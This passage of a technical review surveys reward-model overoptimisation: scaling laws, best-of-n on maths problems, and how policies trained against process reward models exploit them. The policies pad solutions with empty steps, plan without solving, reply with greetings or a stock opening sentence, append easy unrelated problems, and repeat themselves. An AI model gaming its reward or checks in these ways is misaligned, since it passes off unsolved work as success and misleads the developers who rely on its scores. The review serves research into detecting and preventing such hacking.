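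R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k and leaves the regressional part of the gap unchanged. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same across proxies and that distances add, and the paper tests neither assumption over several rounds.

### Later versions of the law

Direct alignment algorithms do not use a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which the toy case used earlier. Solving that formula for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) plus a constant, where β here is the strength of the penalty. DPO then trains the policy π directly on pairs of responses to make this implied reward higher for the preferred response in each pair.

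In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms that train a policy without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms and seven KL penalty strengths. Instead of a gold score, they used a win rate, which measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

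The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used only for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The same rise and fall has therefore appeared under quite different methods, but the exact formula for the fall remains unsettled.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that the smallest model overoptimised most, which seems to contradict the earlier result on policy size. The two results may be compatible, because in direct alignment the policy is its own reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models withstood more optimisation in the original experiments.

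Aouad and colleagues address what the original law left vague, the role of the amount of preference data. In full, their bound on the gain in true reward, for K nats of movement and M comparisons, is

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p the share of all responses in the model that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the ceiling is σ√2 · d, a straight line in d like the αd term in the fitted curves. Past log(1 + 2pM) the ceiling is flat. It does not turn down, so the theory says how much optimisation the data can support and leaves open how much damage further optimisation does.

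The budget K should grow like log(pM). Each doubling of the data then allows another 0.69 nats, which for best-of-n means about twice as many samples. Calculating the budget requires p, a stylised quantity that nobody has measured. With 90,000 comparisons, the ceiling flattens at 7.5 nats if p is 0.01 and at 5.2 if p is 0.001.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects the gold score that optimisation can reach. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. With M as the number of comparisons, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks for the 0.6-billion proxies, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell which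 fits better, but √(log M) fit better for the two larger proxy sizes. The experiments only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy. About 8% of the training prompts were mathematical, as were 14 of the 128 evaluation prompts.

### The same curve on mathematics problems

A year before the gold-model experiments, Cobbe and colleagues reported that accuracy on GSM8K maths problems rose and then fell as a verifier ranked more solutions per problem. The verifier and the generator each had 6 billion parameters, and accuracy peaked at 400 solutions. They suggest that at that point the benefit of a wider search no longer outweighs the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

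By the best-of-n formula, 400 samples correspond to 5.0 nats, or d = 2.23. That is within the range that Gao and colleagues explored, but the result comes from one verifier on one set of problems, so the agreement is only weak evidence about the shape of the curve. If the quadratic form did apply, the decline after a peak at d = 2.23 would be very gentle. The verifier would still retain 96% of its maximum gain at 3,200 samples and would lose all of it only after more than a billion. The form cannot hold indefinitely, because d(α − βd) eventually falls below zero, which is impossible for accuracy.

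A benchmark curve also averages over problems. At 400 samples, accuracy may still be rising on some problems while the verifier has begun to select wrong solutions on others. The curve peaks when the losses start to exceed the gains.

Letting several highly ranked solutions vote on the answer made large samples more useful. With 100 solutions, accuracy was highest when the top three to five voted, and with 3,200, it was highest when about the top 30 voted. Voting helps if the wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly reach different answers, but it would not help against a policy that repeats one learned exploit.

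The position of the peak varies a great deal. The early peaks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* often came below 10 samples, or 1.4 nats. Other experiments found no peak within the range tested. *AgentV-RL* (2026) compared language models prompted to judge solutions with verifiers trained by reinforcement learning to give correct verdicts. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, accuracy with a prompted Qwen2.5-7B went from 53.0% at 32 samples to 50.4% at 64 and 51.0% at 128. With a trained verifier built on the smaller Qwen3-4B, it rose from 73.8% to 76.2% and 79.0%. One percentage point is five problems, so the prompted model's drop could be chance, and the whole comparison spans less than 1.4 nats. It shows that accuracy can still be rising at 128 samples with a better verifier, but not whether it would fall with more samples.

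### Why small samples cannot predict large ones

For problems with a right answer, there is an exact account of best-of-n that requires no fitting. It uses the scorer's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct solutions that pass a threshold, T, against the share of wrong solutions that pass it, F, as the threshold varies. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that accuracy on a given problem depends only on this curve and on π, the policy's initial accuracy:

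accuracy(n) = 1 − (1 − π) · n · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF,

where ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)) is the chance that a random solution scores below the threshold. The term after the minus sign is the probability that a wrong solution wins: any of the n solutions may be the winner, it must be wrong, and the other n − 1 must all score lower.

As n grows, only the strictest thresholds matter, at the end of the curve where F is close to zero. Let s be the slope of the curve there, which is how many times likelier a correct solution is than a wrong one to receive a top score. If no correct solution scores above every wrong one, accuracy tends to

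sπ / (sπ + 1 − π).

For a policy that starts at 30% accuracy, the limit is 98% if s is 100, 81% if s is 10, and 30% if s is 1. If s is 0, as in the toy case, where only the exploit gets the top score, accuracy falls to zero.

The same analysis shows when overoptimisation is possible. If the chance of being correct never falls as the score rises, the ROC curve is concave and extra samples never reduce accuracy. Accuracy can decline only if that chance falls as the score rises over some range, so imprecise scores alone cannot cause a decline.

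Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with few samples put almost no limit on results with many. For any scorer whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any n, there are two other scorers that match it as closely as one likes up to n samples, yet one eventually reaches perfect accuracy and the other reaches zero. This is possible because accuracy with few samples depends on the whole ROC curve. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy by π² + 2π(1 − π)A − π, where A is the area under that curve, and the top 0.1% of scores barely affects A.

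The theorem does not contradict the successful prediction from 1,000 samples to 60,000, because it describes what could happen on a single problem with a deliberately chosen scorer. The scaling-law experiment averaged over many prompts and used proxies from one family, trained on one kind of data. Extrapolation can work if scorers behave regularly at the top of their range, but a single rare exploit is enough to break that regularity.

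In the *ROC-n-reroll* experiments, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy on one GSM8K question up to three samples, but their accuracies diverged with more. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3 verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples, and a noticeable gap appeared only with more.

Measuring s directly takes many samples. A developer has to score about 100,000 wrong solutions to observe 100 above a threshold that only 0.1% of them pass. The ROC curve also depends on both the scorer and the policy, so it can change during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier working without reference answers whose rate of rejecting wrong solutions fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger.

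### From selection to training

Dorner and colleagues suggest that the ceiling for best-of-n may also limit reinforcement learning, though this remains an open question. They show that if the reward is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, then as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal policy approaches the starting policy restricted to outputs that pass. The accuracy of that restricted policy is the share of correct solutions among those outputs, the same accuracy a developer gets by resampling until a solution passes. Actual training only approximates the ideal policy, and it can finish below the ceiling if it drifts towards wrong outputs that pass.

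No fitted law like Gao and colleagues' appears to exist for PRMs or verifiers in mathematical reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues' curve and the experiments in *ROC-n-reroll* both concern selection. For training runs, Gupta and Joshi classify outcomes as delays, plateaus, divergence or collapse, and report accuracies at particular points or the step at which something went wrong. In one run, for example, the reward from a generative verifier separated from the oracle's near iteration 450. Step counts do not carry over between runs with different learning rates or group sizes, so a law needs KL divergence or a similar measure on its horizontal axis.

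The gold model was necessary because human judgement is expensive. In mathematics, reference answers supply a true reward for every solution at almost no cost, so expense does not explain the absence of a similar study. A researcher would have to save the policy at regular intervals, estimate its KL divergence from the initial policy, and record the verifier's score and the true score for several sizes of verifier. A smooth formula may not fit the results, however. In the instruction-following experiments the proxy became gradually less reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point, whereas an exploit that emerges and is reinforced under GRPO can take over within a short stretch of training.

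## What do policies learn when every step earns a score?

The training algorithm has to combine a PRM's step scores before it can update the policy. Reinforcement learning normally adds them, so each step's return is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. A policy can therefore raise its reward by writing more steps, whether or not they help.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, encountered this when they trained the small open model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. The reward was 5 points for a correct final answer plus the sum of the PRM's step scores, each at most 1. They labelled the PRM's training steps automatically, as *Math-Shepherd* does.

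The model started at 24.9% accuracy on MATH, and training on correctness alone raised that to 30.6%. Adding the score of an outcome reward model made no difference. Adding the step scores lowered accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and it fell further in later passes.

One output shows that the policy had learned to earn reward from steps that do no mathematical work. Asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, …, the policy began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The PRM scored these 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, although they are only headings for work that never appears. The output ended in steps such as "Step ready" (0.12), "Step nothing" (0.13) and a single emoji (0.20). The total return was 146.42. Since no step can score above 1, the output must have had at least 142 steps,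 even if the total includes the 5 points for a correct answer.

The PRM scored the empty steps far below the others, but still gave each one 0.13. The five opening steps add up to 4.78, and 100 empty steps add another 13. Thirty-nine empty steps are enough to earn more than a correct answer does.

To check that the scoring was at fault, Gao, Xu and colleagues padded a finished solution to a math problem by hand and compared its return with the original's. One version added lines such as "Step done" and "Step end", another repeated a middle step, and a third repeated the sentence giving the answer. With summed scores, the first two versions earned far more than the original, and subtracting a fixed penalty for each step did not solve the problem in either case. With enough copies of the answer sentence, the third version also beat the original, both under the fixed penalty and under a rule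 that divided the scores by the number of steps.

### Limiting the total

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta. Let p_k be the PRM's score for step k of a solution with K steps. Clip replaces the score with

min(p_k − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. A step above the threshold earns nothing and a step below it costs something, so no amount of padding can push the total above zero.

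Delta gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one:

- p_k − p_{k+1} for steps before the second-to-last
- p_{K−1} for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, which the correctness reward already covers.

When these rewards are added up, every score except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + (p_{K−2} − p_{K−1}) + p_{K−1} = p₁.

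The total is therefore the first step's score, however long the solution is.

The table applies these rules to the five scores from the example, as if they belonged to real steps. It also includes the average and the minimum, but leaves out the reward for correctness. The Clip threshold of 0.90 is illustrative.

| Rule | Five steps | Plus 100 empty steps at 0.13 | Plus 100 steps at 0.98 | One step at 0.98, nothing else |
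|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 17.78 | 102.78 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Clip | 0 | −77 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Every rule except the sum removes the gain from empty steps. Padding that scores well still raises the average slightly, and it does not lower the score under Clip, Delta or the minimum. The last column shows that a single safe sentence ties with a full solution under Clip and beats it under the average and the minimum.

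Delta can also reward padding. Gao, Xu and colleagues prove that the return from any step before the last is that step's own score plus the correctness reward, while the last step gets only the correctness reward. Writing anything after the fifth step therefore raises that step's return by its score, 0.93. The gain is the same for one extra step as for a hundred, so it gives the policy no reason to add more than one. Other designs subtract in the opposite order, rewarding each step for its improvement on the previous state. *SWE-MILE* (2026) does this for software agents, and *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends it for mathematics.

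Clip and Delta each prevented the collapse. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% when only correctness was rewarded. Standardising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse: accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five. Gao, Xu and colleagues also trained five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, adding step scores with Clip and Delta to the correctness reward changed MATH accuracy only slightly, by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the model always chose its most probable token and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when it sampled at random.

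Another problem with averaging is that the policy can still gain by writing comments. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, where they trained a PRM to score each line of a program and divided each score by the number of lines to stop the policy from collecting reward for extra lines. Their labelling method counted a line as good if some continuation of the program passed all its tests, and comments are an easy way to add lines without breaking the program.

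Dai and colleagues responded by labelling comments 0, halfway between a good line (+1) and a bad one (−1). Comments then lower a good program's average but still raise a bad one's. For example, adding ten comments to ten lines that average −0.5 raises the average to −0.25. The incentive is limited, because adding comments cannot raise the average above zero, and a program that passes its tests earns a separate reward.

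### Thinking without solving

Besides padding, policies can exploit a sum of step scores by planning solutions at length and never carrying them out. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Stop Summation*. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one policy wrote seven steps about which identities to use, ending with an instruction to add up the results, but never calculated a value.

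Cheng and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between two uses of PRMs. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin an argument. In training, the usual algorithms add the scores up. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well. Let w be the step with the lowest score. The return from step t is then

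- min(p_t, …, p_K) if t is at or before w
- 0 if t comes after w.

Steps up to the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps receive neither credit nor blame. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues approximate this rule by transforming the scores and then adding them as usual:

p*_i = p_i · exp(−p_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−p_j/T).

The fraction is a softmax over the negated scores, so low scores get the most weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step keeps its full score and the scores of all the other steps drop to zero.

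Their paper works through a response from a real training run. The policy had to rotate one complex number around another. It plans the solution in the first three steps and carries it out, with errors, in the other six. This PRM can give negative scores. The last column repeats the calculation at T = 0.1, the temperature used in the main experiments. All returns leave out the baseline and the KL penalty.

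| Step | PRM score | Summed return | PURE return, T = 1 | PURE return, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
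| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With summed returns, the update makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely. Step 4 scored 0.90 but still becomes less likely because errors follow it. Although the response failed, the policy learns from it to plan and to avoid calculating. The PURE returns are all negative, so the whole response becomes less likely, much as it would under a reward for correct answers alone.

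Using the minimum still leaves an incentive to stop early. If the policy had stopped after step 3 with the same scores, the sum would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54, and the minimum would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. Stopping early raises the reward under both rules, and by more under the minimum. However, summation pushes the policy towards stopping every time an attempted solution goes wrong, while under the minimum the policy has to sample a response that stops early before training can reinforce it.

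The training results fit this. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM they had fitted to the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before this training. When they used the minimum step score and no correctness reward, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, but at step 270 the PRM's reward rose while correctness fell sharply.

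The comparison shows that the rule for combining step scores matters a great deal, but it does not show exactly why. A sum over many steps is much larger than a minimum, so switching rules changes the size of the updates as well as which steps get credit. In the earlier PPO experiments, standardising the scores delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, which suggests that size is part of the explanation.

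*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in an agent that edits video. The reward combined the final result with a judge's scores for each turn, at a fixed weight. After update 30, the turn scores kept rising while the reward for the final result fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The average result on three types of task was then 0.568, barely above the 0.559 from training on final results alone.

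### One step, then none

Cheng and colleagues found two further exploits after replacing the sum with the minimum. In the first, the policy wrote its whole solution as a single step. This happened because the baseline in one version of PURE subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and the transformed scores of two responses each add up to 0.6. A response with two steps is left with 0.4, and a response with ten steps is left with −0.4.

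The training program split responses into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example, the policy had to find the median to the base of an isosceles triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It placed the triangle wrongly on a coordinate grid and got √545, about 23.3, instead of the correct answer, 30. It wrote the solution in one long block, which the PRM could score only as a whole. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum response length, which is the same for every response, so that splitting a solution into more steps adds no penalty.

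In the second exploit, the policy did not attempt the problem. It replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or returned nothing, and the PRM gave these replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's left-to-right architecture, which scores each step using only the text up to that point and so cannot take into account that no solution follows. A polite sentence contains no mathematical error, so it has no low-scoring step to reduce the minimum. All their runs that relied on the PRM alone eventually ended in reward hacking, usually of this kind. The next section describes another policy, also trained on minimum step scores, that collapsed to a single opening sentence.

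To address this, they added a correctness reward for a tenth of the problems. About 800 problems had reference answers, and the PRM alone supervised the other 7,200. A greeting earns nothing on a problem with a reference answer, and this was enough to keep training stable. But the summed version collapsed at step 25 with or without the correctness reward.

The mixture also gave the highest average accuracy on the five benchmarks for all three base models.

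| Base model | Before training | Correctness reward only | PRM only (minimum) | PRM plus 10% correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The mixture's 53.3% average depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23, which has 40 competition problems. The mixture solved 82.5% of them and each single reward solved 60%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and correctness alone averaged 45.3%. The mixture's lead is more convincing for the other two base models, at about 3.5 points without AMC23. All these figures are from the best checkpoint of each run, so the results for the PRM alone do not show the hacking that came later.

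Runs with a PRM also learned faster, reaching a given accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the training steps needed by runs rewarded for correctness alone. The dense scores therefore helped somewhat, at least until the policy began to exploit them.

The mixture can also be unstable. In a further run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores, and training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, long and repetitive responses were common only among wrong answers. At step 361, some responses passed the answer check despite being highly repetitive or hitting the length limit. Five updates later, rewards and accuracy dropped sharply, and the policy then filled its responses with repetition.

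Cheng and colleagues conclude that these repetitive "correct" responses caused the collapse. The answer check covers only the final answer, and their PRM's training data contained no such repetition. Using the minimum step score doesn't prevent the problem, because copying a good step leaves the lowest score unchanged.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly the timing. Cheng and colleagues also tried giving such responses a reward of 0, which should have prevented the collapse if those responses caused it, but this helped little. They explain that the policy switched to repeating itself in different words, which their repetition measure missed because it looked for identical strings. That is plausible, but the causal claim still lacks a successful test.

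### Which exploits survive without summation?

In the conference version of *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues call summation the primary cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, repeats their account. The results in *Stop Summation* support a narrower claim, that summation rewards padding with empty steps, reinforces planning even when the solution fails, and brings on the collapse much sooner. But one-step solutions, greetings and repetition all appeared in runs that used the minimum instead of the sum.

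Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, provide a test from outside that project. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a generative PRM that judges each step and then the whole solution. In one version, the reward was

0.4 · (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 · (final verdict),

where the final verdict is 0 or 1. This reward uses an average, so it can never exceed 1. The policy still learned to write more steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps by training step 270, breaking simple additions into several calculations.

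Averaging the step scores rewards extra correct steps because they dilute the wrong ones. If one step is wrong, the fraction of correct steps is 18/19 in the shorter solution and 38/39 in the longer one. The longer solution gains only 0.011 in reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, so if all 16 solutions to a problem receive the same final verdict, differences of that size determine the whole update. Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using the PRM, and averaging gave the lowest accuracy.

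Dividing rewards by the number of steps can also push the policy towards fewer steps. In another version, each correct step in a solution with K steps earned 1/K and each incorrect step earned −1/K. The algorithm standardised these rewards across all the steps in the group, then summed them within each solution. The policy learned to put its entire solution inside a single step tag.

An example shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose that 15 of the 16 solutions have ten correct steps each, and the other has one correct step. Each of the 150 steps gets a reward of 0.1 and the single step gets 1, so the mean is 0.106 and the standard deviation is 0.073. The single-step solution gets an advantage of about +12.2 for its step reward, while the first step of a ten-step solution gets about −0.8. Rahman and colleagues gave this part of the advantage a weight of only 0.2, but that still leaves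 a difference of 2.6 between two fully correct solutions. PURE's version with the step-level baseline had a similar flaw, because its advantage also depended on how many steps the policy declared.

The best-performing version, which Rahman and colleagues call Selective Advantage, started from the final verdict and used the step verdicts only as a filter. It ignored correct steps in low-scoring solutions and incorrect steps in high-scoring ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy again inflated its solutions. As they grew longer, the PRM marked few steps as incorrect, and the filter had almost no effect.

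One exploit worked without combining step scores. When the reward was only the final verdict, with no format rules, the policy attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the appended problem and returned a perfect score. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on MATH500 and two sets of competition problems fell to nearly zero. Training with an outcome reward model, which gives no step scores, improved smoothly until about step 400 and then also collapsed.

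Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to responses with more than one answer or with any text after the answer. Under those rules, a policy trained on the generative PRM's final verdict averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with a reward based on reference answers.

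## Do process reward models check logic or style?

In Gao, Xu and colleagues' PPO run, a PRM scored the heading "Understand pattern" 0.98. The heading contained no mathematics, so the PRM must have been responding to something else. Researchers can find out what a PRM responds to by editing a solution in a known way and comparing its scores before and after. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, did this for two widely used open PRMs, then trained policies against scorers from the same two families.

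### Editing a solution and scoring it again

PRM-BiasBench is built from ProcessBench, a public set of step-by-step solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit to the solutions or their questions. Four leave the mathematics intact, while the other four change or delete the question or insert an unfounded assumption into the reasoning. GPT-4o also checked that each edit did what it was supposed to, and the researchers inspected by hand any pair of original and edited versions whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

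The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Order changed within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
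| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rewording the solutions barely changed either PRM's scores. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs act as "fluency detectors" instead of verifying reasoning, but the row for changed numbers is evidence against this. In one example, a solution says that Jeff walks 3 miles to work, and the edit changes the distance in the question to 8 miles. The solution is still just as fluent, so a scorer that measured only fluency would give it the same score. The Qwen PRM's scores fell by 0.85 on average.

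The two PRMs differ more clearly on the inserted assumptions. In one solution about remainders on division by 20, the edit adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20", which nothing in the problem supports. The Qwen PRM's score changes cluster near −1 and near 0, so its average change of −0.78 suggests it caught about four in five of these edits. Skywork's average score fell by only 0.15.

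Part of that difference comes from what each PRM predicts. The Qwen PRM's developers trained it to locate the first error, so Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest step score. Skywork's PRM estimates the probability of success at each step, and for it they used the score of the last step. An unfounded assumption in step 1 is an error, but if the later steps never use it, the final answer stays the same, and a PRM that predicts success need not give the solution a much lower score. Skywork's high scores may therefore be reasonable predictions of whether the answer is correct, but they still mislead a developer who uses them to check the reasoning.

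The paper's text and summary table conflict on mismatched questions. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises an unrelated question, with score changes peaking near −0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly fails to detect it. In the table, however, the Qwen PRM has the larger mean change, −0.32 against Skywork's −0.20. Skywork's standard deviation is 0.25, so at most 15% of its changes can be −0.8 or lower, whatever the shape of the distribution. The text and the table can't both be right, so the study doesn't settle which PRM is better at detecting a mismatch.

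Tiwari and colleagues also used the PRMs' gradients to search for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked very well on a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM but much less well on the two larger PRMs.

### Scoring without the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had earlier altered the inputs of two Skywork PRMs and two scorers built on Llama 3.1. Removing the question changed the scores least, swapping in another problem's question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues also cut parts of the solution. Scores changed most when they deleted every step and left only the final answer, so these scorers depend heavily on the written reasoning.

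They then tested whether the altered scores could still pick good solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the Llama outcome reward model chose among 8 from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama.

| Input to the scorer | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | Llama outcome reward model, 8B |
|---|---|---|
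| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |

Xu and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as minimal. That is true of the Skywork column, but selection added only 2.1 points there even with the question. In the Llama column, selection added 10.4 points, and removing the question lowered that gain by 3.0 points, or 29%.

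Most of the benefit still remained. An innocent explanation is that solutions usually restate the facts they use. Anyone can check "3 miles to work and 3 miles back, so 6 miles per day" without seeing the question. But a scorer that sees only the solution can't detect a coherent answer to a different problem. Rahman and colleagues' policy exploited a similar weakness by appending an easy unrelated problem, although their PRM was given the original question.

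Both studies fit the view that PRMs check consistency, or whether the numbers in a solution agree with one another and with the question. This goes beyond checking style, but it doesn't test whether each step follows logically. For example, the assumption that a and b are greater than 20 is consistent with every other line of the solution, but it is wrong because nothing implies it. A scorer has to follow the argument to notice that.

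### How training labels create blind spots

Some of these blind spots come from the labels. To build the Qwen PRM, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*) first used the *Math-Shepherd* method, which labelled each step according to whether any of eight attempts to finish the problem from that step succeeded.

Such labels can often be wrong. Suppose a step is wrong, but each attempt still has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer. The probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, so 57% of such steps are labeled good. Suppose instead that a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that each attempt succeeds only 5% of the time. All eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, so 66% of these steps are labeled bad. Requiring more successful attempts would reduce the first kind of mistake and increase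 the second. Zhang and colleagues found that performance got worse as they raised the threshold.

They compared this method with two others by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each method's labels. On ProcessBench, a PRM has to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a PRM can't score well by accepting every solution.

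| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to finish the problem | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts from a 72B language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two measures rank the label sources in opposite orders. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs. But there is reason to expect some conflict, because best-of-n accuracy counts only final answers. Accepting a bad argument for a right answer therefore doesn't lower a PRM's accuracy, but rejecting one can.

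Developers who choose PRMs by their best-of-n results therefore tend to select ones that judge the answer. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in four open PRMs, including the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and Skywork's 7-billion-parameter one. These PRMs gave their lowest step score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so the PRMs often worked like outcome reward models.

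ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Whether a model finds that step depends heavily on its training labels. In Zhang and colleagues' results, pooled over all 521 solutions, one Qwen model found it in about 4% of cases after training on the *Math-Shepherd* data and in 33% after training on human labels. The released Qwen PRM, which started from the same model, found it in 56%, and Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM found it in 17%. Inserting an assumption that leaves the answer intact creates the same kind of case, so these results support the low sensitivity that Tiwari and colleagues measured for Skywork.

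The released Qwen PRM did better because Zhang and colleagues filtered its training data. They kept a solution only if the eight attempts and a language-model judge both indicated the same location for the first error. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, about 40% passed this filter, and a model trained on those alone performed as well as one trained on the judge's verdicts for the full set.

Requiring two labelling methods to agree removes the mistakes that only one of them makes, but not those they share. Both methods label the step "Let's solve this problem step by step" as good, because a judge finds no error in it and a capable model can continue from it to the right answer. The label is accurate for that step, but it causes problems when a policy writes the sentence and stops, which the models that supplied the training solutions had presumably done rarely, if ever.

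### Training a policy against each scorer

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for secondary-school students. The PRM's score was the only reward.

In the run against Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Its average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 (above 0.9, according to the abstract), while its accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem on a 30-problem exam.

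In the run against the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

This is the same exploit that Cheng and colleagues' policy, also trained on minimum step scores, used when it output "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The policy could not recover under GRPO, because identical outputs receive identical scores, so the reward has no further effect.

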